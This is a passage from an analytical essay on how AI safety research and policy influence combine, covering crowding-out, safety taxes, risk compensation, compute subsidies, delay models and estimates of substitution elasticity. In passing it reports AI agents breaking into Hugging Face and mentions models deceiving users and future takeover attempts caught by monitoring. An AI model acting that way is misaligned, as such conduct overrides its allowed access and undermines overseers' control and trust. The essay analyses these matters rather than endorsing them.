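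The withdrawn money may move to the other input, although the formula treats it as lost to both. A large funder might want 60 per cent of the field's spending to go to research and always adjust its own grants to get there. If a small donor gave a dollar to research, the large funder would move 40 cents of its own money from research to influence. If she gave the dollar to influence, it would move 60 cents from influence to research. Either way, research would gain 60 cents and influence 40 cents, so her choice would make no difference.

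### Could safety work displace the response to warning signs?

*Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium*, a 2026 essay, argues that c is now high for much of safety research and gives two mechanisms.

One is commercial. An AI company has selfish reasons to invest in safety, because accidents damage its brand and lead to lawsuits and regulation. It will fund safety work until another dollar would earn more spent on making its AI more capable. If a donor pays for the same kind of work, the company has less reason to pay for it and can spend the money on capabilities instead. According to the essay, it is therefore much less useful to fund work that an AI company might produce within a couple of months anyway.

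The other mechanism works through warning signs. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that AI agents OpenAI was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the month before. According to the essay, companies have had much stronger commercial incentives to invest in safety since the break-in. Incidents like this make companies, governments and the public more aware of risk, and they put more effort into safety. That effort reduces the number of incidents, so awareness fades and effort falls again. When a donor's safety work prevents incidents, others therefore put less effort into safety, much as the heating does less when someone lights a fire in a room with a thermostat.

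How much less depends on the strength of the response. Suppose that one unit of safety work removes as many warning signs as would have prompted g units of effort from others. As others cut back, some of the warning signs return, so they don't cut back by the full g. If the response is smooth and proportional, the reduction settles at

c = g/(1+g)

If g is 1, half of the donor's contribution remains, and if g is 9, a tenth does. Under these assumptions c stays below 1, so the work never becomes completely useless. The essay's conclusion that it "may be mostly useless" requires g to be well above 1.

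But political responses often aren't smooth. One large incident might lead to an international treaty that a dozen small ones would not. Work that prevented that incident would then displace far more effort than it added, and c would be above 1. For this reason, the essay argues that such work could be slightly harmful, at least while AI systems are too weak to take over the world. It argues that good monitoring and restrictions become very important once AI systems could take over without them, and it expects the warning signs from then on to be mainly takeover attempts that companies catch internally.

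The essay exempts work that hardly affects warning signs, such as ambitious attempts to solve alignment and research on how to verify compliance with a treaty. It also allows that people who care about catastrophic risk may do safety work inside companies better than others would, and may notice when a company is only covering up a problem. It advises donors to fund policy advocacy or treaty verification. So the argument doesn't simply favour influence over research. A single c_R for all research would hide the difference between ambitious alignment work, which keeps its value, and a method for stopping the current generation of AI agents from misbehaving, which may lose most of its value.

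Others doubt that warning signs prompt much effort. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* argues that a disaster works as a warning only for people who already understand what it would mean, and calls it callous to hope for one. If Anyone Builds It's *Will there be warning shots?* says it is quite possible that people would respond to a large and fairly clear warning with half-measures, or in ways that backfire, and compares this to the response to COVID-19. If they are right, g is small and ordinary safety research keeps most of its value. The essay relies on advocates to strengthen the response, and mentions one in Germany who finds that politicians are often shocked when he explains the Hugging Face incident in detail. But the more effective these advocates are, the larger g becomes, and the more effort a donor displaces by preventing incidents.

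Preventing an accident also has value that c leaves out, because c measures only effort. Companies and governments also take time to cut back in response. If AGI arrives before they do, the donor's work will have added its full amount when it mattered.

A response may not even require an accident. *Warning shots a theory*, another 2026 essay, argues that fairly harmless incidents and public statements about the risk can move policy, perhaps far enough. A researcher who shows in a controlled test that a model will deceive its users may raise the alarm without anyone getting hurt. Such research adds warning signs, so its c could be negative, meaning that it draws in effort from others.

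Policy advocacy provokes a reaction too. *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium* acknowledges that technology companies will probably lobby harder against a better-funded opponent. That would cancel part of the donor's influence even if nobody on her side withdrew money, so c_I would be above zero. The essay argues that the companies would have to spend much more than the advocates to cancel their progress, because the public distrusts the companies and the advocates have the truth on their side. It gives no figures, and the claim about truth will persuade only those who already agree with the advocates. A better reason to think that c_I could be low or even negative is that even weak rules could bring warning signs to light, as *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations* suggests. For instance, a duty to report incidents might let a government learn of dangerous behaviour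 that a company would have kept to itself, and respond with effort of its own.

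## When policy decides how much safety work is done and used

Policy influence can increase the amount of safety research, for example when a reporting rule leads a government to pay for more of it. Influence also affects which safety techniques companies use. The CES function leaves out both effects because it treats research and influence as separate stocks and combines them only at the end. Other models include one effect or the other, and their results differ on whether the scarcer input limits progress.

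### The safety tax

Developers usually give something up to make an AI system safer. In *Alignment Tax*, markovial and Dakara define the safety tax as what a developer gives up by building an aligned system instead of an unaligned one, which may be money, staff time, computing power or performance. They credit Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, with distinguishing two ways to deal with the tax. One is to make companies and governments willing to accept it, which takes influence, and the other is to reduce it, which takes research.

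Suppose a method for monitoring AI agents would cost a company 5 per cent of its revenue, and the company is willing to give up 3 per cent. Researchers could cut the cost below 3 per cent, advocates could raise the company's willingness above 5, or the two could meet at 4. A law could also close the gap, since a company that faces a large enough fine has to pay. If each unit of influence adds a points to willingness and each unit of research takes b points off an initial tax t, the company adopts the method when

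aI + bR > t

This is a weighted sum, so σ is infinite and there is no scarcest-input limit.

The sum describes only small changes near the threshold. If no technique exists, researchers have no cost to reduce. markovial and Dakara call the worst case "Max Tax", in which making a system safe removes all of its performance. A company willing to accept that loss has agreed to go without the system, so influence has produced restraint but no safe AI. In the best case, "No Tax", safety adds no cost and the company has no reason to leave the technique out, so neither more willingness nor a further cut in cost changes anything.

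The tax can also rise again after it has fallen. *Safety tax functions* distinguishes problems that researchers can solve once from problems like computer security, where each advance in the technology creates new ways to attack. For problems of the second kind, the field may need more research or more willingness just to keep a measure in use as AI systems improve.

The safety tax can be high for each use of a safe agent but low overall. *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated* proposes reserving expensive and very safe agents for tasks that could lead to a catastrophe, which are fewer than 1 per cent of all tasks. If a safe agent costs ten times as much as an ordinary one and handles 1 per cent of tasks, total costs rise by only 9 per cent. But someone has to identify the dangerous tasks first, and any they miss go to an ordinary agent.

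### One safety budget for many techniques

A developer usually chooses among many safety techniques at once. *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, an essay from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, describes this choice as a curve showing how much safety the developer gets for each amount of usefulness it sacrifices. Better techniques push the curve outwards, so the same sacrifice gives more safety. With a larger safety budget, the developer moves along the curve, giving up more usefulness for more safety.

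For example, suppose researchers have 30 equally valuable techniques, whose costs rise in equal steps from a third of a per cent of revenue to 10 per cent. A company with a safety budget of 2 per cent of revenue can afford the cheapest three, and one with a budget of 8 per cent can afford six. The first company could also afford six if researchers had 120 techniques, with costs rising in equal steps from a twelfth of a per cent to 10 per cent. The number adopted grows roughly in proportion to the square root of research times budget, which is the Cobb-Douglas function with equal weights. So although the adoption rule for a single technique is additive, σ is about 1 for the whole collection. This means that no techniques are adopted without some influence, but more research can keep increasing the number adopted even if influence stays fixed.

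The ceiling returns if researchers stop finding cheaper techniques. If every technique costs at least 1 per cent of revenue, a budget of 2 per cent pays for two at most, however many exist. Researchers could still find better techniques to replace those two. Whether a small budget limits safety therefore depends on how close to zero researchers can bring the cost of the cheapest useful techniques.

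The curve assumes that the developer picks the measures that add the most safety for the resources they require. According to Redwood Research, this assumption is reasonable when a developer shares the safety advocate's beliefs but is in a hurry, or when staff can negotiate directly over which measures to adopt. It is misleading when the pressure comes from people with other beliefs. A company that wants to calm its employees will adopt whatever calms them with the fewest resources. Outside assessors have to concentrate on risks they can explain to their audience, and legislators have to choose verifiable measures in advance.

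In those cases a technique can be cheap and effective and still go unused because nobody with power asked for it. The essay therefore recommends rating such techniques by political feasibility, which includes the cost to the developer. Influence strictly limits the use of a costly technique that no one demands, even if the company spends generously on other safety measures. This limit depends on whether the people with influence want the right thing, and little on the total amount of influence.

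### When developers spend safety gains on performance

A company can adopt a safety technique without becoming safer. GovAI's *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* describes a scenario in which a breakthrough lets everyone align many AI systems at a fairly low cost, but several years later the systems that companies deploy are as risky as before.

Modeling Cooperation, which built the web app with the political scientist Robert Trager, explains this by risk compensation. People take more risks when an activity becomes safer, as some cyclists may do when they wear helmets. The extra risk usually cancels only part of a helmet's benefit, but AI companies also have rivals, so they may use the whole safety gain to build more capable systems.

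A simplified example with one company shows how this can happen. The company chooses a capability p, up to a limit of 100, beyond which development is too expensive. The risk of disaster is p/R, where R is the stock of research, and a disaster destroys the system's value. The company therefore maximises p(1 − p/R), which is largest at p = R/2. As long as R/2 is within the limit, the risk is 50 per cent however much research there is.

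Suppose a law makes the company pay a fine of k times the system's value after a disaster. The company then chooses p = R/(2(1+k)), unless that is above 100. The table compares no fine with a fine equal to the system's value (k = 1).

| Research | Capability, no fine | Risk, no fine | Capability, with fine | Risk, with fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 50% | 25 | 25% |
| 200 | 100 | 50% | 50 | 25% |
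| 400 | 100 | 25% | 100 | 25% |
| 800 | 100 | 12.5% | 100 | 12.5% |

Without a fine, doubling research from 100 to 200 doubles capability and leaves the risk at 50 per cent. More research makes the company safer only after it has reached the performance limit. With the fine, the company is more careful and reaches the limit later, so research reduces risk only above 400. Modeling Cooperation reaches the same conclusion from the full model. Safety improvements may help most when companies care little about safety and already operate at the limit, while companies that are somewhat careful may respond to a small improvement by taking more risks.

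The risk in the example is the smaller of 1/(2(1+k)) and 100/R. The first term depends only on influence and the second only on research, so the stronger input sets the risk, which is the reverse of a scarcest-input limit. At 200 units of research, only a larger fine would reduce the risk. At 800 units, only more research would, unless the fine were more than three times the value of the system.

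A different law can make the two inputs work together. If the government caps capability at 50 and imposes no fine, the risk is 50/R whenever R is above 100. Doubling research from 100 to 200 then halves the risk, whereas it had no effect without the cap. Halving the cap also halves the risk, so the inputs multiply and σ is 1.

Modeling Cooperation notes that a safety breakthrough could also help researchers build more capable systems, which would raise the performance limit and bring back some risk compensation. In the full model, a breakthrough can increase total risk, but only under assumptions that are unlikely to hold in practice.

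### Compute subsidies

Governments and cloud companies can influence AI developers through the price of computing power (compute). *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) uses a model in which developers buy compute and divide it between safety and performance. Each developer's chance of winning a fixed prize equals its share of total performance. If a disaster happens, nobody gets the prize and everyone suffers a loss.

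Each developer produces safety and performance according to

safety = A · X_s^α · p^(−θ)

p = B · X_p^β

Here X_s and X_p are the compute spent on safety and performance, and p is performance. Safety is the odds that this developer doesn't cause a disaster. The exponent θ measures the safety tax. A high θ means that greater performance makes safety much harder to achieve, while a negative θ means that it makes safety easier.

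Doubling both kinds of spending multiplies safety by 2^(α−θβ). With α and β at 0.5, that is a fall of 16 per cent if θ is 1.5, but a rise of 19 per cent if θ is 0.5. Cheaper compute leads developers to buy more for both purposes. So when developers are identical, cheaper compute makes a disaster more likely if θ is above α/β and less likely if θ is below it. (The paper's introduction states the condition the wrong way round, but the abstract and the derivation agree with this version.)

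Jensen and colleagues also consider subsidising one of two developers. In their example, one developer is twice as productive as the other at turning compute into performance, and the subsidy halves the recipient's price of compute. When θ is high, the safest choice is no subsidy. If one developer must receive it, it should go to the more productive one, because a larger lead reduces the pressure on that developer to cut corners. At somewhat lower values of θ, subsidising only the more productive developer is the best policy.

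When θ is low, both developers are willing to invest in safety, but subsidizing the more productive one pushes the weaker one to cut corners. It is then better to subsidize the weaker developer, provided that either of them could cause a disaster. If only the winner could cause one, it is better to subsidize the more productive developer whenever θ is above −1.

A large enough subsidy for one developer makes a disaster arbitrarily unlikely at any θ, because rivals can no longer compete and the recipient can turn to safety. This result assumes that the prize is fixed. A developer that also gained from better performance apart from the prize might keep pursuing it.

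In the model, subsidising the developer that takes safety more seriously reliably helps only if the winner alone can cause a disaster and the other developer believes that safety is very easy to achieve. When the two disagree less about how hard safety is, subsidising the careful developer can be worse than subsidising its rival, because the rival cuts corners to keep up.

Jensen and colleagues checked these claims by solving the model at many parameter values but did not prove them. If the claims hold, safety progress in the model is not limited by its scarcest input, because more influence can do harm even when influence is scarce. Research can also change whether influence helps or harms. For example, a general compute subsidy that is dangerous at θ = 1.5 becomes useful if safety researchers bring θ down to 0.5.

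### Time as a source of research

Cook and Corlouer left policies that delay AI out of their model. Such a policy can add to the stock of research even if it pays for none. If researchers produce r units a year and AGI arrives after T years, the stock at arrival is rT, ignoring what existed at the start. If policy delays arrival by D years, the stock is

R = r(T + D)

If researchers produce 10 units of safety work a year and have six years left, they will produce 60 units. A one-year delay would add 10 more if they keep up their pace, as would raising their yearly output by a sixth. The gain from each year of delay equals the field's yearly output, so a faster field gains more.

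Delay and research effort substitute for each other quite easily here. The elasticity of substitution is 1 + T/(2D), where T is the number of years left and D is the length of the delay in years. It is 4 for a one-year delay with six years left, and falls towards 1 as the delay gets longer. It stays above 1 because the six years will pass even without a delay, so having little influence over timing does not cap what research can achieve. In Stone-Geary terms, delay has a negative threshold, as nitrogen did in the crop trials.

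The formula leaves out what happens during the delay. If dangerous systems are already in use, each extra month gives them another chance to cause a catastrophe. Rivals may also use the time to catch up.

### A risk ceiling and a development deadline

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) includes these costs in a model of the last stage of AI development. The stage begins with an AI that fully automates software engineering and ends with one that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. A developer divides its compute between customers, capability research and safety research. At full speed, the stage takes 18 months, compute doubles every six months, and the three uses receive 45, 50 and 5 per cent of it respectively.

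Two stocks grow during this time: capability F, which rises from 0 to 1, and safety knowledge Z. Together they determine the hazard, which is the monthly rate at which an irreversible loss of control over AI would occur:

hazard = (h(F) + k(F) · pace) · e^(−Z)

h(F) is the danger of having a model of capability F in use, and k(F) is the danger of moving to a stronger one. Adding 0.69 to Z halves the hazard of the current model and all later ones.

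Nobody knows how productive safety research is, so Gan treats its productivity as an unknown number, a. At a = 1, a month of safety research with the usual 5 per cent share of compute removes 8.3 per cent of all later hazard. If the developer used all its compute for safety, it would learn only 2.74 times as fast, because in this scenario half of learning needs no dedicated compute and the other half has diminishing returns.

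A regulator wants to make two promises before it knows the value of a. The first is that the hazard will stay below 0.049 a month across three leading companies. The second is that no level of capability will arrive more than 12 months late, because by then a rival could catch up.

Without any safety knowledge, the final model would have a hazard of 2.82 a month just from being in use. This is 57 times the ceiling, so Z has to reach at least the logarithm of 57, or about 4.05. At a = 1, Z can grow by at most 0.236 a month, and reaching 4.05 takes at least 17.2 months. At other productivities, the total time T has to satisfy

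a · T ≥ 17.2 months

Productivity and time are multiplied together, so σ is 1 and neither caps what the other can achieve. At half the fitted productivity, for example, the developer needs at least 34 months. The limit comes from the rival. The two promises allow 18 + 12 = 30 months, so no rule can satisfy both if a is below 0.57.

The calculation generously assumes that the developer uses all its compute for safety and none to make progress. Gan therefore looks for a policy that would work. In his main candidate, the developer spends a year on safety research alone and then follows the original development schedule a year late. Compute has quadrupled by then, so capability research needs only an eighth of it instead of half, and the rest is free for safety or customers. The table shows three versions.

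| Months of safety research alone | Compute use afterwards | Lowest a that keeps both promises | Five-year customer services lost | Chance of catastrophe at a = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | all spare compute to safety | 0.69 | 13% | 2% |
| 12 | usual 5% to safety | 1.08 | 4.7% | 9% |
| 7.5 | 40% to safety | 1 | 4.1% | 8% |

At full speed, the chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent. The version in the top row is the most robust, with only an 8 per cent chance even at a = 0.69, but it leaves customers without services for 30 months. Between 0.57 and 0.69, Gan can't say whether any policy would work.

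By the same formulas, a developer could meet the ceiling without delay if research were about one and a half times as productive as the fitted value and all the customers' compute went to safety. If research productivity, a, is zero, no delay is long enough. Gan calls the lowest productivity that the regulator can't rule out "the binding input". On this view, a study that measured how much safety research reduces risk could make an impossible promise feasible, even if it discovered no new technique.

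The numbers are judgements that Gan took mainly from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. He set a = 1 so that a one-year pause would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 40 per cent, which is the group's estimate for a regime of outside risk assessment. The scenario is therefore not evidence that safety research is that productive. Gan also reports much lower estimates of the danger, including medians of 5 to 10 per cent in surveys of AI researchers. Using them doesn't change the bounds on a, because he scales the ceiling down with the hazard.

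The model also assumes that regulators can measure the hazard. The Redwood essay argues that a legal limit on takeover risk is implausible. It predicts that companies will run a risk of something like 10 or 20 per cent a year, and that governments would do something far more drastic than set a limit if they believed the risk was that high. On this view, if a company appeared to stay within a limit, the risk assessment would probably be wrong.

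### What a month of delay is worth

Whether an extra month of delay helps depends on how much the developer learns and how dangerous its current model is. Gan writes the value of a short pause, per month, as

mA − w

where m is the knowledge gained in a month, A is the total hazard still ahead, and w is the monthly hazard of the current model while development stands still. At the start of the stage, with the usual safety share, this is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.117. A month's pause therefore removes roughly 0.117 of the 1.386 in total hazard. If the developer moves its idle capability compute to safety research, the value rises to 0.255.

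Later months are worth less because the current model is more dangerous and there is less hazard left to prevent. With the usual safety share, a pause after month 15.9 does more harm than good. Influence over timing can therefore have a negative marginal product, which the CES function doesn't allow.

Pausing later can be better if stronger models make safety research more productive. In the basic scenario, a one-year pause with extra safety work does the most good at the start, when it cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 15 per cent. If research becomes three times as productive over the stage and half of early knowledge goes out of date, the best time to start the pause moves to month 9.2.

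If safety research achieves nothing, m is zero and the formula gives −w, so a pause only prolongs the danger. But the formula assumes that compute stays constant during the pause. If compute keeps growing, the developer passes through the dangerous later levels faster after resuming. A one-year pause at the start then reduces the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points, even though safety research has achieved nothing. Slowing down steadily instead, by limiting capability research to 7.7 per cent of compute, also uses up the year but raises the chance by 5.4 points.

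The form of the rule also affects the risk. At a quarter of the fitted productivity, a developer that slows down just enough to stay within the ceiling takes 52 months longer than at full speed. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is still 75 per cent, the ceiling raises it by 20 points, because the lower monthly risk accumulates over many more months. Under the same conditions, fixed minimum shares of compute for safety and customers reduce the chance by 15 points, and the developer still meets the deadline.

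A regulator can also use its influence to increase safety research without delaying development. In a companion paper, Gan (2026), *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, a regulator moves compute from customers to safety research and leaves the development schedule unchanged. If customers give up services worth 11.5 per cent of what they would have received during the stage, and most of the extra safety work comes early, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 per cent. Among the rules Gan tested with the same loss to customers, the best one that also slowed capability research lowered the chance by less than one additional percentage point.

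Both papers treat the rival as a fixed deadline, but a real rival would react. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, shows that when more companies share a fixed pool of resources, more of the pool goes to speed. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) examines when two companies would slow down without government intervention. Each may hold back because it expects the other to race if it doesn't. Faster safety progress makes this restraint more likely, so research can produce some of the delay that would otherwise require policy. But if danger rises in proportion to how far capability outruns safety, both companies may still race even when safety progresses almost as fast as development can go. Each races if it expects the other to, and more research alone may not change that expectation.

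## What is known about the elasticity of substitution

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of σ between AI safety research and policy influence. The ρ of 0.3 in Cook and Corlouer's model is a guess.

The closest evidence is about computing power and researchers' labour, two inputs to research that makes AI more capable. Economists want to know whether labour can replace compute because AI systems may soon supply a lot of research labour while chips remain scarce. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, as knowing of no good estimate of σ for this pair either. An estimate for compute and labour wouldn't transfer to safety techniques and political access. But σ is likely to be harder to measure for research and influence than for compute and labour, which at least have market prices.

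### Two estimates from four AI companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made a first estimate from data on DeepMind (2014–24), OpenAI (2016–24), Anthropic (2022–24) and DeepSeek (2023–24). Each observation covers one company in one year. (The years listed add up to 25 observations, but the results report 27.)

Their method relies on the rule for the cheapest mix of inputs, in which σ determines how strongly the mix responds to relative prices. In logarithms, the rule for compute and labour is

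ln(K/H) = constant + σ · ln(w/r)

Here K is research compute, H is the number of staff, w is the wage and r is the price of a unit of compute. Each company has its own constant, which accounts for lasting differences between companies.

The headcounts come from PitchBook, a business database, and include operations and product staff. The wages come from company accounts for DeepMind up to 2023 and OpenAI up to 2018, and otherwise mostly from job postings and salary websites. For compute prices, Whitfill and Wu use the rental rates of the chips that each company probably used. The research compute figures are the roughest. According to a news report, OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and Whitfill and Wu apply that ratio to every company in every year.

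With these data, the estimate of σ is 2.58, so compute and labour look like gross substitutes. When Whitfill and Wu replace compute with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, the estimate drops to −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the Leontief value.

The table shows how both estimates change with the sample and the method. Standard errors are in brackets.

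| Version | σ with compute as the input | σ with near-frontier experiments as the input |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| From 2020 only | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |
| Local wages used to correct for reverse causation | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

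When Whitfill and Wu allow for errors in the data, the standard errors of the main estimates rise to 0.66 and 0.42. Both estimates are still more than two standard errors from 1, one above and one below. They describe the other versions as qualitatively similar, which is true of the right-hand column. In the left-hand column, the estimate from 2020 onwards is less than one standard error above 1, and the estimate with different compute prices is below 1.

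### How one history gives two values of σ

A hypothetical company shows why the definition of the input matters. Over several years, wages rise tenfold relative to the price of compute. The company's staff grows tenfold, and its research compute and largest training run each grow a thousandfold. Compute per person therefore grows a hundredfold in response to a tenfold change in relative prices, so σ is 2.

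If we count experiments instead, σ is 0.5. The largest training run has grown as fast as research compute, so the company can run only as many near-frontier experiments as before, and experiments per person have fallen to a tenth. Each one needs a thousand times as much compute at a tenth of the relative price, so it costs a hundred times as much relative to a wage. This hundredfold rise in relative price has led to a tenfold fall in experiments per person.

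Raw compute is the better measure if methods that work on small models reliably work on large ones. Whitfill and Wu allow for partial extrapolation by multiplying the number of experiments by a fixed factor, which is 1,000 if experiments at a thousandth of full size are good enough. A fixed factor doesn't affect σ. But if researchers have got better at extrapolating over the decade, the estimate leaves out the resulting growth in the number of useful experiments.

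A further problem, specific to the estimate of −0.10, is that research compute is always a third of training compute in the data, so the number of near-frontier experiments never changes for any company. Whitfill and Wu warn in a footnote that this could make the estimate badly wrong. The regression explains ln(K/H), which by construction is the logarithm of training compute minus the logarithm of headcount, less a constant. Because the regression also controls for training compute, the only variation left to explain is in headcount. A σ near zero therefore means that, for a given amount of training compute, headcount did not respond to the price of labour relative to compute.

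Whitfill and Wu point out that if raw compute were the right input, controlling for training compute shouldn't change the estimate, but it changes the estimate a great deal. This would be a good argument against using raw compute if they had measured research compute separately. But training compute is part of the quantity they are trying to explain, so the estimate would probably have changed whichever version was right.

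The assumed third may be wrong. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Whitfill and Wu co-wrote, cites an estimate that only 10 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs and 90 per cent to experiments. This puts the ratio of experiments to final training at nine to one instead of one to three, although the two figures may define research differently. An error that stayed the same throughout would not affect the estimates, because the constants would absorb it. But if the true ratio changed between 2014 and 2024, both estimates are wrong.

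Better algorithms further complicate the first version because they let a company run the same experiment with less compute. Suppose the hypothetical company's algorithms also became ten times as efficient. The price of useful compute would then have fallen a hundredfold relative to wages, and useful compute per person would have risen a thousandfold, so σ would be 1.5 instead of 2. Adjusting only the price would give a σ of 1. The 0.89 in the table comes from changing only compute prices. If that change represents better algorithms, the quantity of compute needs the same correction, which would raise the estimate again.

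### Do companies pay what the inputs are worth?

The method assumes that each company has chosen the cheapest mix of compute and researchers at the prices in the data, but there are reasons to doubt this. Some AI companies get compute through partnerships with cloud providers that also invest in them, and may not pay the ordinary rental price. A company may buy chips to serve customers, or to prepare for a time when AI does more of the research. It may also want more researchers at the current wage but have too few managers to absorb them quickly.

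For example, suppose that one per cent more researchers would speed up a company's progress by 0.5 per cent, and one per cent more compute by 0.2 per cent. To minimise its costs, the company would spend two and a half times as much on researchers as on compute. If it spends more on compute than on researchers, its spending doesn't reflect marginal products, and a σ calculated from that spending may not describe its technology.

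*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* defends using spending data by arguing that a company's choices at least reveal what it believes about marginal products. This is reasonable when managers can freely adjust both inputs, but less so when contracts or the pace of hiring determine the mix.

A gap between price and marginal product biases the estimate of σ only if the gap changes over time, because the company's constant absorbs a fixed gap. The gap may have changed for labour, for example. Whitfill and Wu use salaries, assuming that these have stayed a constant share of total compensation. If equity has become a larger part of what researchers earn, the price of labour has risen more than the data show. In the hypothetical company, if wages had risen a hundredfold relative to the price of compute instead of tenfold, σ would be 1 instead of 2.

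Causation may also run the other way. If researchers become better at using compute, companies will pay them more and give them more compute, and the extra compute would look like a response to higher wages. Whitfill and Wu therefore predict each company's labour costs from wages for skilled workers in its area, which shouldn't depend on how the company does research. The results hardly change. In the near-frontier version, however, local wages predict relative labour costs only weakly, with a test statistic of 9.9, and economists usually want at least 10.

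### Has compute or labour become a hard limit?

Forethought considers a ρ of −0.2, which corresponds to a σ of 0.83, and finds that unlimited research labour would make AI software progress about 30 times faster. This is the CES ceiling, which with equal weights is 2^(1/0.2), or 32.

One objection to low values of σ comes from the history of the field. By a rough count, the compute available for AI experiments has grown by about eight orders of magnitude since 2012 and the number of people doing frontier research by three or four, so the ratio of compute to labour has risen at least ten-thousandfold. If the inputs were poor substitutes, one of them should have been close to useless at the start or end of this period.

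The strength of this objection depends on σ, as the CES formula shows. Suppose compute and labour have equal output elasticities today. In 2012, when compute was ten thousand times scarcer relative to labour, the output elasticity of labour would have been only about 0.02 at ρ = −0.4, and doubling the number of researchers would have sped up progress by less than 2 per cent. At ρ = −0.2, doubling them would have sped it up by about 9 per cent. The first speed-up is hard to believe and the second is low but not absurd, so the objection counts heavily against a σ of 0.7 or less and only mildly against 0.83.

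Research spending also suggests that σ is not below 1. If it were, compute's share of research budgets should have shrunk as compute became cheaper, but Ho and Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI, guess that compute still takes 59 to 75 per cent of OpenAI's research spending.

The usual reply is that the scarce input is near-frontier experiments, not compute. The largest training runs have grown about as fast as the compute for experiments, so the number of near-frontier experiments has stayed roughly the same. Companies have had to spend far more on compute just to keep that number from falling, which would explain their budgets even if the elasticity of substitution is low.

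This reply creates a similar difficulty for labour. If labour had grown ten-thousandfold while the number of experiments stood still, researchers would now be the nearly useless input. So the reply also requires useful labour to have grown much less than headcount. This is somewhat plausible. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), like many models of research, assumes that people working in parallel may duplicate one another's work, so doubling research less than doubles the rate of progress. If useful labour grew only tenfold from a balanced start, its output elasticity at ρ = −0.4 would have fallen from 0.5 to 0.28, and companies would still have good reason to hire.

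A σ of exactly zero remains hard to defend, even for experiments. A company whose researchers worked ten times more slowly could still use extra compute to search through thousands of model designs with little supervision, whereas a σ of zero would make that extra compute useless.

The dispute is still open. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, from September 2026, calls Whitfill and Wu's findings inconclusive. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, from October 2026, says only that compute for experiments "could be a strong complement" to labour, and leaves that compute out of its model.

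### A Cobb-Douglas fit over five decades

In *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, Douglas and Verstyuk (2025) relate long-run progress in AI to the total computing capacity of the United States and the number of its computer scientists and systems analysts. They use a Cobb-Douglas function with an exponent of 0.2 on compute and 0.8 on labour. They measure progress by papers, patents, chess ratings and test scores, including an index they built from 8,858 combinations of task and dataset.

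Labour's exponent of 0.8 comes from the share of pay in the value added of American research and development firms, and assumes competitive markets. Only the overall level of each curve is fitted to the data. The function explains 88 per cent of the variation in papers, 93 per cent in patents, and between 66 and 79 per cent in the other measures. It also accounts for why papers and patents doubled only every ten years while computing capacity doubled about every two. Test scores improved faster than the function predicts, perhaps because AI's share of all computing has grown.

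This is a good result for such a simple function, but it doesn't establish that σ is 1, because Douglas and Verstyuk assume Cobb-Douglas and don't compare it with other values of σ. They also make the very important assumption that research productivity has no trend, while acknowledging that it might be growing exponentially.

The table illustrates why, using a case in which labour is constant and compute doubles every two years for 50 years. It shows how much output grows if the output elasticity of compute is 0.2 at the end of the period, and what productivity trend would bring the total back to the Cobb-Douglas figure.

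| ρ | σ | Growth in output from compute alone | Productivity trend needed to match Cobb-Douglas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.25 | 2.9-fold | rises 4.9% a year |
| 0 | 1 | 32-fold | none |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 19,000-fold | falls 12% a year |

The total growth is consistent with gross substitutes if researchers are getting better at their work, and with gross complements if new ideas are getting harder to find. The path between the first year and the last would differ somewhat between the two cases, but productivity needn't change at a constant rate. Even a long record of inputs and output therefore can't determine σ without a separate measure of productivity.

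Ho and Whitfill also infer the exponent on compute from spending shares, but they get about 0.67 because they look at OpenAI rather than research firms in general. A single Cobb-Douglas function would give compute the same share everywhere. The gap may only mean that a frontier AI company differs from an ordinary laboratory. But if compute's share of spending on the same kind of research rose from the lower figure to the higher one as compute became cheaper, σ is above 1.

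### Minimum rules in single plots and whole fields

Agricultural economists testing Liebig's law of the minimum found that a smooth function can also fit well when every part of the system obeys a strict minimum rule.

In 1992, Quirino Paris compared several functions on data from a well-known corn trial in Iowa, in which experimenters had given plots different amounts of nitrogen and phosphorus. Some of the functions let one nutrient partly replace the other, while others set the yield by whichever nutrient was more limiting. Because no function was a special case of another, he used tests designed for rival models. The best function had a separate curve for each nutrient and set the yield by the lower of the two. In that function, more nitrogen raises the yield by less and less until phosphorus becomes limiting, and then has no effect. So a crop can show diminishing returns to each nutrient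 even when neither can replace the other.

Peter Berck and Gloria Helfand showed in 1990 why farm data might look smooth even if each plant's growth is limited by its scarcest input. Soil and water vary across a field, so different plants run short of different things. As a farmer adds nitrogen, plants reach their limits one after another, so the average yield levels off gradually.

A simple case shows the arithmetic. Suppose every plot gets N units of nitrogen, while its water is anywhere from 0 to 100 units with equal likelihood. Each plot yields the smaller of the two amounts. The average yield is then

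N − N²/200

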